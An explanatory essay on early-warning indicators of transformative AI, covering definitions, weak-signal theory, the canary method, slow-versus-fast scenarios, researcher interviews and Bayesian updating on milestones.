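# Early-warning indicators of transformative AI and how to judge them

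## What an early-warning indicator is and what makes one useful

An early-warning indicator is something people watch because it should change before a larger event or as it begins. Most have nothing to do with AI. Companies watch competitors' land purchases and patent filings, which can reveal a plan to enter their market. American journalists watch the pizzerias around the White House, because a sudden order suggests that officials expect to work through the night. *Competitive intelligence and strategic surprises* (2012), an essay on business strategy, gives both examples. Both indicators are ambiguous, since officials may order pizza because of a war but also for a birthday.

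Forecasters, AI companies and governments now watch for signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. They look at test scores, investment, employment figures and accidents, but much of this evidence has more than one explanation. A government wastes money and credibility if it reacts to a false sign, and it may lose the chance to prepare if it overlooks a true one.

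### What counts as transformative

Researchers adopted the term "transformative AI" in the late 2010s because the older terms, "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", define AI by its likeness to humans, and AI might radically change an economy without resembling a human mind. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed in 2016 that AI would count as transformative if it "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe referred to long-term impacts that may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Dafoe, writing alone, referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, defined the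 term by capability, as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find all four somewhat ambiguous. Dafoe does not say how radical a change must be, and a very wide range of systems lies between one that plays a video game and a superintelligence. To make the historical comparison more concrete, they plotted world GDP and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years. Both rise sharply at the industrial revolution. Electricity and the internal combustion engine changed daily life greatly, but neither on its own seems to have changed human well-being so sharply.

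They also distinguish three claims that people often confuse. AI might irreversibly change one important domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. It might spread through many sectors, as electricity did. Or it might change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Only the third would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI.

Another approach is to measure how much human work AI replaces. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in half or more of economically useful work. An economist could in principle measure that share, but the threshold is a choice, and their survey shows that changing it can shift forecasts by decades. In the summer of 2018 they asked people at three AI conferences when AI systems could feasibly do various shares of the tasks that humans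 do for pay, and 164 completed the survey. The median respondent gave even odds that AI could do half of those tasks within 10 years, 90 per cent within 25 years and 99 per cent within 50.

The definition in that survey also concerns humans whom AI has replaced, whereas its questions concern tasks that AI could feasibly do. Price, law, trust and the slow reorganisation of firms can all delay replacement after a task becomes feasible. An observer who defines transformative AI by capability will therefore treat an excellent test result as the arrival of transformative AI, or something close to it. An observer who defines it by economic effect will treat the same result as an early sign, an unknown number of years ahead of the event, and will watch adoption next.

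The definition by effect can also be ambiguous. Suppose this year's systems would remake the economy over two decades if progress stopped today, and their successors would do it in two years. Karnofsky's wording doesn't settle which generation was transformative. Even so, governments and companies need warning of the effects, which is a good reason to define transformative AI by them and to treat capability as evidence that it is coming.

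### Weak signals

Management scholars took up the problem of early signs after the oil crisis of the 1970s. The central figure was H. Igor Ansoff, a founder of strategic management. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms surprised by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, the lack of which people had blamed for earlier business surprises. He thought firms perceived strategic information too late to respond and had planning cycles too long for fast-moving events.

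His remedy starts from a scale of knowledge. Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, give its five levels:

1. The manager senses a threat or an opportunity.
2. The manager knows the source of the change.
3. The manager knows, at least roughly, the nature, size and timing of its effects.
4. The manager knows some of the possible responses, and may have begun one.
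5. The manager knows the outcome or can reasonably project it.

A weak signal is an observation that takes the manager only to level one or two. Ansoff advised managers to match their response to the quality of their information. At the lowest levels they should find out more, then make larger commitments as their knowledge improves. Mankelwicz and Kitahara read him as criticising managers more for searching too little and too late than for missing weak signals. *Preparation, not prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, likewise emphasises an organisation's readiness to detect change and respond to it.

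Many hospitals, for example, keep lists of early signs of a possible cardiac arrest, according to CBS News' *Facing Ambiguous Threats*. A nurse who spots one calls a team of critical-care nurses and respiratory therapists, who quickly judge whether it needs further action and a specialist's attention. CBS News reports that these teams have dramatically lowered the number of cardiac arrests at some hospitals. Because the first response takes little effort, the nurse can often be wrong without doing much harm.

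If this scale were applied to AI, a rumour that one company's systems now do a surprising share of its research would be at level one or two. It would justify a request for data and a few analysts' time, but hardly a halt to development. A government that could estimate the size and date of the effects would be at level three and could begin to draft measures.

In *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) explain why an organisation must act before the evidence is clear. As its environment grows more complex, the organisation has less time to react, but it needs more time because it has also become more complex. It must therefore start responding when it knows less. They also describe the three filters that Ansoff thought a signal must pass: how the organisation gathers information, its managers' mental models, and the interests of those managers who would lose importance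 if the news were true.

Holopainen and Toivonen's *Weak signals* notes that Ansoff's concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition. His successors proposed too many. In *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, van Veen and Ortt (2021) reviewed 152 papers and found 68 descriptions of a weak signal, the most common of which occurred five times. From a cluster analysis of the keywords, they concluded that weakness is best understood as distance from the perceiver's frame of reference. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who dismissed the iPhone at its launch in 2007 as too expensive and inconvenient because he did not know of the subscription model that would spread its cost. If they are right, the same test result can be a strong signal to an AI engineer and a weak one to a finance minister, and more data will not help the minister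 much unless someone explains what they mean.

A more practical objection is that weak signals are too plentiful. Roberta Wohlstetter studied why the United States military failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. She concluded that officials had relevant signals but could not pick them out from a mass of irrelevant ones, which counts against collecting ever more weak signals. Van Veen and Ortt describe strong signals as those that companies deliberately look for and whose meaning is obvious. A good indicator brings an observation closer to being a strong signal because the observer decides beforehand what to look for and what a given reading will mean.

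### Kinds of indicator

Economists sort indicators by timing. A leading indicator changes before the event, a coincident indicator changes with it, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For transformative AI, orders for chips and data centres are a leading indicator, because developers need the hardware before they can train larger systems. The share of paid work that AI systems do is a coincident indicator. National productivity statistics are a lagging indicator. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, often raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary innovations.

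Lagging indicators can settle whether transformative change has occurred, but they are especially poor at warning of it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that transformative change of any degree is practically irreversible, meaning that by the time anyone can say it has occurred, no motivated group could undo it. If they are right, a lagging indicator comes too late to help anyone prevent the change, though it can still help people adapt.

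Whether an indicator is leading or coincident depends on the event in question. The share of AI research done by AI systems is a coincident indicator of AI research automation, and it may be a leading indicator of changes in the wider economy.

Indicators also differ in form. A milestone is a single achievement, a trend is a quantity measured repeatedly, and an incident is a harmful or unexpected event in the world. In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for forecasts about one of each. The milestone was OpenAI beating a professional human team at the video game Dota 2. The trend was the computation needed to train notable systems, which had been doubling every 3.5 months, and they asked whether that would continue for another five or ten years. The incident was someone using deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings, to affect the coming American elections.

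Milestones, trends and incidents each have a weakness as indicators. A milestone is easy to recognise once someone reaches it, but it doesn't measure progress before then. A trend shows the current level and rate of change at any time, but people are tempted to extrapolate it further than the data allow. Incidents can reveal behaviour that no test was designed to detect, but the number recorded depends as much on who reports them as on how often they happen.

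### The four outcomes

Anyone who plans to act on an indicator has to choose an alarm threshold, the reading above which they will act. There are then four possible outcomes, depending on whether the reading passes the threshold and whether the event happens within a stated period.

| | Transformative AI arrives within the period | It does not arrive within the period |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
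| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

The period matters because without one no alarm could ever prove false, since the event might always come later. The definition of transformative AI matters just as much. Suppose AI becomes able to do half of all paid tasks but the economy hardly changes. An earlier alarm would count as a hit if transformative AI is defined by capability, but as a false alarm if it is defined by economic effect. Lowering the alarm threshold will usually turn some misses into hits but also produce more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

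### Five questions to ask of any indicator

1. Does it come early enough to act? The test is whether the lead time, which is the time between the warning and the event, exceeds the time that a response takes. Six months' notice may be plenty for a company that can delay a product and useless to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

2. Is it much likelier if the event is near than if it is not? The first of those probabilities divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Record investment in AI could precede a transformation or the collapse of a bubble, so on its own it does little to tell them apart.

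3. Can outsiders observe it? Much of the most telling evidence sits inside the companies that build AI, and they largely decide what to publish. A regulator may do better with a rougher measure that it can check than with a precise one that it must take on trust.

4. Can it be gamed or misread? Mankelwicz and Kitahara distinguish signals that someone sends on purpose from those that nobody intended, and a company's announcement about its own model is plainly sent on purpose. Even an honest test score can mislead, for instance if the test questions were among the model's training data.

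5. Would any reading change a decision? If a ministry would do the same thing whatever the number turned out to be, the number may be interesting but it is no use as a warning. Officials can find out by writing down, before the reading comes in, what they would do at each level.

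## How candidate indicators are found

Listing things that AI cannot yet do is much easier than identifying which of them, once achieved, would mean that far more progress is about to follow. Surveys of experts rarely help, because they usually ask when human-level AI will arrive rather than what to watch in the meantime. Projects that track AI progress measure many things without ranking them by importance. *Canaries in Technology Mines* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2020) pointed out this gap and proposed a method for filling it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a book chapter first published as a journal article in 2021, developed the method and added a second example.

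### From milestones to canaries

The method rests on the idea that some capabilities unlock others. For example, stochastic gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. Cremer and Whittlestone call a capability that unlocks others a canary, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. They took the comparison from an article by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni.

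The organisers first choose an event that they want to be warned of. There are then three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the event. The organisers ask each expert about something they know at first hand. A machine-learning researcher might describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist the human abilities they find lacking in machines. Each limitation becomes a milestone.

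2. Experts draw a causal graph. An arrow from milestone A to milestone B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible or more likely. People from different disciplines draw the graph together, and they vote if they cannot agree.

3. Experts pick out the canaries, which are the milestones with significantly more outgoing arrows than the rest. The 2021 version also admits bottlenecks, meaning milestones that offer the only route to an important later one. The experts decide for themselves how many arrows are enough.

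Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low bar in the last step because they would rather devote slightly too many resources to monitoring false canaries than miss a real one. They also want canaries to start public debate. If a milestone is a sign that some application is close, a government could consult the citizens whom the application would affect before companies deploy it.

### A trial on human-level AI

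Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs as well as an average adult on the key cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. Their definition is based on the AI's capability rather than its economic effect.

Cremer and Whittlestone drew their 34 milestones from interviews with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020. Nine of the experts worked in machine learning and five were computer scientists specialising in AI. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, and one expert each from animal cognition, neuroscience, neuro-informatics and engineering. The interviewers asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do. (Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and today's language models depend on it.) The resulting milestones range from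 grammar and common sense to conscious perception.

The graph had a much narrower base, because the two authors drew all the arrows themselves, without a workshop of experts. They describe it as far from definitive and one of many possible graphs. They used a fuzzy cognitive map, a type of graph in which each milestone can have any value between 0 and 1 and each arrow can have a weight, so that a computer can simulate how progress spreads. But they left out the weights, and in practice they chose the canaries by counting arrows.

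The 2020 paper names two canaries and the 2021 version three:

- Symbol-like representations, the ability to break an input into separate, abstract parts that a system can label and recombine. The authors expected progress here to help AI with grammar, with mathematics and with forming concepts, and to make a more flexible memory possible.
- Flexible memory, which lets a system keep what it has learned, find it again and use it for new tasks.
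- Positing unobservables, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as a number or someone's intention. This is the one added in 2021.

The paper explains each arrow linking flexible memory to an ability that depends on it. A system must retrieve and alter what it has stored to reinterpret old data in the light of new information, to learn from a changing stream of data, and to go on learning over time. When rewards come long after actions, it has to remember what it did. To draw an analogy, it has to compare a new case with earlier ones.

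These arguments are plausible, but the number of arrows depends partly on how the authors divided up the milestones. They kept each interviewee's own terms and acknowledge that some milestones may describe the same problem. For example, "learning from dynamic data" and "continual learning" are so close that a single argument covers both arrows. Merging them would leave flexible memory with four explained arrows instead of five, even though nothing about AI would have changed.

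The other example in the 2021 version is entirely hypothetical and concerns language models and elections. The organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. Suppose they reply that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. A workshop of machine-learning researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the language skills that a more convincing bot needs. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that one resulting canary might be sentiment analysis, the detection of attitudes in text. The example shows that the method can warn of a specific harm as well as a general capability, and experts should find it easier to agree on such narrow questions.

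### What became of the canaries

AI systems have since reached some of the milestones that the canaries were supposed to make possible. In the summer of 2025 an OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Language models also write grammatical prose. On the graph, both grammar and mathematical reasoning depend on symbol-like representations.

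A competition score shows only what a system can produce, while the canary describes how it works inside, so the score doesn't establish that AI now has symbol-like representations. Training may have produced such representations unintentionally, or the model may have solved the problems another way, in which case the arrow was wrong. An official told in 2021 to watch this canary would have had no agreed test for it, because Cremer and Whittlestone left building benchmarks to later work.

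Flexible memory is also difficult to judge. In 2024, researchers still treated continual learning as an open problem and held a workshop on it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. A system can partly work around the problem by keeping notes in a file that it consults and revises, without any change to its trained network. Such a system satisfies the wording of the canary because it can store and reuse knowledge. It may not satisfy the experts, who also wanted AI to reinterpret old data without retraining from scratch.

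The definition of positing unobservables refers to visual scenes, but language models work with numbers and intentions in text. An Olympiad medal requires reasoning about many abstract quantities, so it is weak evidence that a robot could infer what a person across the room intends to do.

The graph also largely left out the route that AI development took. Progress between 2018 and 2023 came largely from bigger models and more training data. One of the 34 milestones was scalability, defined as learning to deal with new features without disproportionately more data, larger models or more computing power. Developers instead supplied more of all three. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could pass the American bar exam even though it had no long-term memory beyond its training and the text it was given. Interviewers who ask what deep learning lacks will hear more about missing ideas than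 about how far the existing ideas could go with more resources.

This is only one trial, using a graph made by two people, and the canaries may still turn out to be necessary for human-level AI as a whole. Cremer and Whittlestone argue that the realistic alternative is for each scholar to guess alone, which they expect to go wrong more often. They also say that only repeated trials can establish how accurate the method is. Two of the problems they raise would remain even if the graph were accurate. Its arrows don't show timing, so a canary might come years before the next milestone or almost at the same time. The graph would also help people who want to reach advanced AI faster.

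### What makes a good milestone

The difficulty of reading the canaries suggests two requirements for any milestone. It should be defined by something AI does, so that observers can agree on whether AI has reached it. It should also directly test the ability that matters, because a substitute that works for people may not work for machines. People who play excellent chess can usually reason well about other things, but chess programs reached champion level by searching through moves, without any general ability to reason. The bar exam is a similar substitute for legal practice.

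Milestones that begin "the first time an AI does X" are especially easy to reach by accident. In 1984, a program called Racter wrote a published book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, whose nonsensical prose interested readers mainly because a computer had produced it. Similarly, a system that corrects spelling mistakes would meet the milestone "an AI contributes to a public software project without supervision". A better indicator would be the share of a random sample of user-reported faults that the system can repair to the maintainers' satisfaction, because this tests useful work and can be tracked over time.

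Even this measure would drift, because once AI can repair the easy faults, people will use it to do so, and only the faults it can't repair will remain open. The success rate might then stay flat while the systems improve. A fixed set of old faults avoids this problem, but developers may train new models on the published repairs, and the maintainers who judged the original repairs may have left the project.

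A long list of milestones can also seem broader than it is. If twenty milestones all depend on the same skill, a single advance may achieve them all. One milestone that requires an ability AI systems still lack, such as learning from experience, may be a more useful indicator than those twenty together.

### Contrasting a slow path with a fast one

In another method, the forecaster describes a slow path and a fast path, each as plausible as possible, and uses the observations that differ between them as indicators. One analyst did this in January 2025 for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 per cent of economic activity.

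On the slow path, making models larger brings diminishing gains. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, keep improving at tasks with clear right answers, but this success doesn't carry over to messier work. AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, mostly disappoint. AI only doubles the speed of AI researchers. By 2035 it is as much a part of daily life as the smartphone, but it has not overturned the social order.

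The factor of two reflects Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of someone's work *s* times faster, their work overall becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If half the work becomes ten times faster, the overall speedup is about 1.8. Even if that half becomes a thousand times faster, the overall speedup is still just under 2, because the other half takes as long as before.

On the fast path, AI systems generate good training data for their successors and run huge numbers of experiments, so computing power makes up for shortages of data and talent. Agents become truly useful in 2026, and several breakthroughs let AI learn continuously and handle messy tasks. Even on this path, the analyst found it hard to imagine general intelligence before the end of 2028 without a lot of luck.

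The comparison produced nine indicators:

- reasoning improves steadily and beyond mathematics and code;
- AI handles work that doesn't fit in a chat window, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's own files;
- systems become harder to trick;
- agents come into wide use;
- people give AI longer and longer tasks;
- AI spreads beyond early adopters;
- a larger model brings a broad advance, preferably before the end of 2025;
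- spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically;
- at least one breakthrough as important as reasoning models occurs each year.

On the fast path, most of these should have shown major progress in 2025 and more or less all of them in 2026.

The Olympiad medal does little to distinguish the fast path from the slow path. It fits the fast path, but the slow path also included increasingly impressive results in mathematics, and competition problems are about as self-contained as tasks can be.

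The length of task that AI can complete should be more informative, because on the slow path AI has particular trouble with problems that take people more than a few hours. In August and September 2025, several of the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues estimated that current systems could complete software engineering tasks that take people one to two hours, which is consistent with either path. One researcher assumed for planning purposes that this length would double every four months. Starting from an hour and a quarter, it would reach five hours in the spring of 2026 and 40 hours a year later. A forecast this specific can be proved wrong on a known date, which makes it far more useful than a general expectation of progress.

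Other items on the list are harder to settle. Some of the interviewees compared future systems with coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, but the list requires AI to spread beyond early adopters, and AI researchers are early adopters. Two people could also disagree, even in hindsight, about whether a given year contained a breakthrough as important as reasoning models.

The list also depends on how fast the analyst thinks progress would be. Some people think AI could speed up research enormously by doing competent engineering quickly and cheaply, without any breakthrough. If they are right, a year without a breakthrough would be falsely reassuring. Others argue that research is limited by computing power and by judgement about which experiments to run, so faster engineers would add little. The analyst considered AI's effect on AI research the most important difference between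 the paths, but left it off the list because people outside the companies might not be able to see it.

### Asking researchers

Field and colleagues invited 182 AI researchers to discuss the question, and 25 agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. The interviewers found seven interviewees through publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

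They asked which milestones might indicate that AI was rapidly accelerating its own development, and often what evidence would change the interviewee's mind. Twenty-two interviews contain an answer. These were the commonest:

| Milestone | Times named | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability, including long tasks | 8 | 10,000 lines of code, all correct |
| Proof that something is possible | 5 | A system trains a modest language model by itself |
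| Growth in productivity | 3 | Companies no longer need researchers |
| Direct help to researchers | 3 | AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive |
| Companies keep their best models to themselves | 2 | Very advanced systems remain in internal use only |

Even coding ability came up in only about a third of the 22 interviews. Since the question was open, someone who didn't mention a milestone may still have thought it important. Several interviewees also referred to the same source, the measurements of task length that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had published about five months earlier. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than eight separate judgements would be.

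Answers that only one interviewee gave were sometimes more interesting than the popular ones. A doctoral student would be impressed if AI proposed a new training method and showed that it worked on a large model. A researcher at a technology company wanted tests of whether AI can evaluate a research idea, especially in a field it wasn't trained on. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad. If they are right, judging ideas is a bottleneck in Cremer and Whittlestone's sense, and a better candidate for a canary than another advance in coding.

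One researcher at a leading company named the loss of human understanding of AI as a milestone. People would first be unable to explain how a model works, then unable to follow its reasoning, and finally unable to grasp its achievements even with its help. In the 2019 and 2020 interviews, experts had named the ability to interpret a network as something AI research still needed. Experts may therefore treat understanding of AI systems as a requirement for progress or expect progress to reduce it.

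Answers also varied with the interviewee's employer. Most of those at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections prove false. Sceptics replied that the companies depend on investors and have reason to exaggerate. Some interviewees also noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would probably choose different milestones than a mixed panel would.

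The study is a limited source of numbers. About one in seven of those invited took part, the sample was not random, and the first author alone developed the categories. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research internal, but the figure in the abstract for a similar expectation is 17 of 25. Such counts evidently depend a good deal on how the answers are sorted.

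### What the methods share and what they miss

All three methods give weight to whether AI can sustain a long piece of work. Flexible memory is one of the canaries, continuous learning is among the breakthroughs that the fast path needs, and the interviewees watch the length of coding tasks. Only task length has a measurement that outsiders can follow, but a system might manage long coding tasks without being able to learn from them, so observers would have to test memory separately.

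Only the canary method involves explaining why one advance should lead to another, but it provides no dates and can miss a route that depends more on money than on new ideas. Scenarios put events in order and include adoption and investment, but two paths cannot cover every possibility. AI might transform research inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly, and some indicators would then suggest transformation and others would not. Interviewees may see a change before the public does. However, they know most about their own work, and the milestones they named concern AI research far more than its effects on everyone else.

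None of the three lists includes an incident, such as an AI system causing harm in a way nobody had tested for. That is understandable, since surprises are hard to name in advance. Governments and companies that rely on these methods will also need a way to report and investigate events that were not on any list.

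## How much a signal should change a forecast

Forecasters who observe an early-warning indicator can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how much to change their forecast. They start from the base rate, which is the probability of the event before the observation, and then judge how likely the observation would be if the event were coming and if it were not.

### Bayes' rule

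The rule is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. After an observation,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives the fast path to advanced AI a 20 per cent probability and the slow path the other 80. The signal is a large jump over the next year in AI scores on a test of long coding tasks. The forecaster thinks this jump has an 80 per cent probability on the fast path and a 40 per cent probability on the slow path, so the likelihood ratio is 2. If the jump occurs, the odds of the fast path double from 0.25 to 0.5, and its probability rises to 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent.

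A year without a jump is also evidence. Its probability is 0.2 on the fast path and 0.6 on the slow path, so the likelihood ratio is one third. The odds fall to 0.083 and the forecast to 7.7 per cent. In this example the missing jump is stronger evidence than a jump, because it divides the odds by three while a jump only doubles them. It is also easier to overlook, because nobody announces it.

Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible changes average out to the original forecast of 20 per cent. The jump has an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 48 per cent, so the forecaster has a 48 per cent chance of moving to 33 per cent and a 52 per cent chance of moving to 7.7 per cent. The same balance holds for any signal, so anyone who would raise a forecast on seeing a signal must lower it, at least slightly, if the signal fails to appear.

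Most of the difficulty lies in judging how likely the signal is on the slow path. If the fast-path probability stays at 0.8, the forecast after a jump varies a great deal:

| Probability of the jump on the slow path | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% |

The base rate matters as well, so people who agree about what a signal means can still make different forecasts. A colleague who accepted the likelihood ratio of 2 but began at 1 per cent would end at 2 per cent, while one who began at 50 per cent would end at 67 per cent.

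### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose scores jump on a second test, and this jump on its own would also have a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two results are independent on each path, the forecaster doubles the odds again, to 1, and the forecast becomes 50 per cent.

Benchmark scores tend to rise together, however. Developers run the same new model on both tests, and an improvement in reasoning or coding may raise both scores. Once the first score has jumped, the second will probably jump on either path, say with a probability of 0.88 on the fast path and 0.80 on the slow one. Given the first result, the second has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which raises the odds from 0.5 to 0.55 and the forecast from 33 to 35 per cent.

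The error grows with the number of tests. After five more jumps of this kind, a forecaster who doubled the odds each time would reach 94 per cent, while one who multiplied them by 1.1 each time would reach 45 per cent. Even 45 per cent may be too high, because each additional test probably adds less evidence than the one before.

In the same example, the second test is more informative if its score does not jump than if it does. The probability of no jump is 0.12 on the fast path and 0.20 on the slow one, so seeing no jump would lower the forecast from 33 to 23 per cent. When one score stays flat while others rise, it is therefore worth finding out why.

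Opinions can be correlated in the same way, like those of the AI researchers who cited the same METR measurements of task length.

### Milestones that fell

Predictions about milestones have often failed because people overlooked other ways of reaching them. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would also have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without having general intelligence.

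Suppose someone who shared Hofstadter's view had put the probability of a champion chess program at 0.9 if general intelligence was near and 0.05 if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 18, and a champion program would have raised their forecast that general intelligence was near from 20 per cent to 82 per cent. But fast computers and a good search method were enough to build a champion, so the 0.05 should have been much higher. At 0.8, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and the forecast would rise only to 22 per cent.

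Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist from whom Cremer and Whittlestone took the idea of canaries, had absorbed this lesson by 2020. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints his article with a critic's objections. Etzioni refused to count victories at games such as Go as canaries because people had done most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He pointed out that AlphaZero, a program that learned to play world-class Go in a few hours, had hardly broadened its scope since 2017. He proposed four canaries instead:

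- AI formulates its own learning problems, as a learner driver does who notices a weakness in parking and decides to practise it;
- cars drive themselves as well as people do;
- an AI doctor can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues;
- AI passes limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with the voice assistant Alexa on a rich topic.

AI has clearly reached the last of these. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, anyone can have a long conversation with a machine about almost anything. Nearly four years later, people still dispute whether human-level AI has arrived, and the economy has not changed on the scale of the industrial revolution. Self-driving cars are a partial case, since driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities but run in areas their operators have carefully prepared. No AI does a doctor's whole job.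 AI systems can now write and run machine-learning experiments, but people dispute how far they can choose worthwhile problems for themselves.

Etzioni illustrated the conversation test with a Winograd schema, a type of question devised by Hector Levesque. He told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. To answer, a system must work out that "it" means the trophy. Alexa replied that it didn't know. Yet, as a comment on the *Response* notes, GPT-2 had already raised the best language-model score on such questions from 63 to 71 per cent. People score about 92 per cent, and later models closed most of the remaining gap.

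A language model that has read a vast amount of text can often solve the schemas from patterns in how people write, without needing the common sense about the physical world that they seemed to require. Another commenter thought the narrow format would be easy to optimise for, and that an expert who knew how to trip up machines would provide a much harder test. Solving the schemas was therefore weaker evidence of human-level AI than the likelihood ratio implied. It was rather better evidence that computers would soon hold fluent conversations.

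Etzioni also expected "ample time" to prepare between when a canary falls and when human-level AI arrives. The critic accepted most of the canaries but thought this was contradictory, since an AI that could do a doctor's whole job would presumably be close to human level already. A milestone may have a high likelihood ratio because it comes so near the event, but then it gives little lead time.

### Do people dismiss milestones only after they fall?

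A common reply is that sceptics treat a task as proof of intelligence until a machine does it, and then decide that it was easy. In *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, Wood (2023) collected comments from people he had surveyed about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. One respondent noted that people had considered protein folding a major sign until AI solved large parts of it. Another had once thought the Turing test a good early-warning sign but no longer did.

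The reply is somewhat persuasive. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so no milestone can count as a hit yet. Even a good indicator would look like a false alarm until the event it predicts happens. Small updates also add up. Ten independent milestones, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would together raise a forecast from 20 to 39 per cent, but someone who dismissed them one at a time would stay at 20.

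Seeing how a machine reached a milestone can reveal that the estimated probability of reaching it on a slow path was wrong. Deep Blue showed that search alone could win at chess, which was a good reason to lower the likelihood ratio for chess. That reason would have been much weaker if a single general system had learned chess alongside medicine and law.

Etzioni chose certain milestones as "canaries" and took the fact that they had not been reached as evidence of how far away human-level AI was. Under Bayes' rule, an unreached milestone can be evidence that human-level AI is far away only if reaching it would be evidence that such AI is nearer. A sceptic may decide after the event that a milestone meant nothing, but to be consistent must also give up any reassurance they took from it before it was reached.

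Wood recommends naming canaries in advance, so that events can show a person's view of the future to be wrong. This would be more useful if each canary came with two probabilities, one for how likely it is if the view is right and one for how likely it is if the view is wrong. Some of the signs his respondents suggested, such as "behavior that was not planned", are likely under almost any forecast, and a reader of his post remarked that nearly every sign on the list had already occurred.

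### Conditional trees

Researchers can also ask people directly which events would change their forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of doing this. Their target event was human extinction (a population below 5,000) caused by AI before 2100.

They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record of prediction. Each interview took about an hour:

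1. The interviewee estimated the probability of extinction.
2. They suggested events, each at least 10 per cent likely by a date such as 2030, that would greatly raise the estimate.
3. They chose the best one, made it more specific, and gave a new estimate on the assumption that it had happened.
4. They did the same for two later dates, assuming each time that the earlier events had occurred.

The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Its staff then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters, all of whom thought extinction very unlikely, spent about a minute on each question and later about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set.

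To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty an answer would remove on average. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a forecast. It is 1 at a probability of 50 per cent and 0 at a probability of 0 or 100 per cent. The value of a question is the forecast's present entropy minus its average entropy after the answer, with yes and no weighted by their probabilities. Dividing this value by the present entropy gives the percentage of uncertainty the question is expected to remove.

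In the worked example, the forecast of 20 per cent has an entropy of 0.722 bits. A jump in scores would raise the forecast to 33 per cent, which is closer to an even chance, so the entropy would rise to 0.918. No jump would lower the entropy to 0.391. The expected entropy is 0.48 × 0.918 + 0.52 × 0.391, or 0.644. Learning whether scores jumped therefore reduces the entropy by 0.078 on average, or about 11 per cent, so most of the uncertainty remains even with a likelihood ratio of 2.

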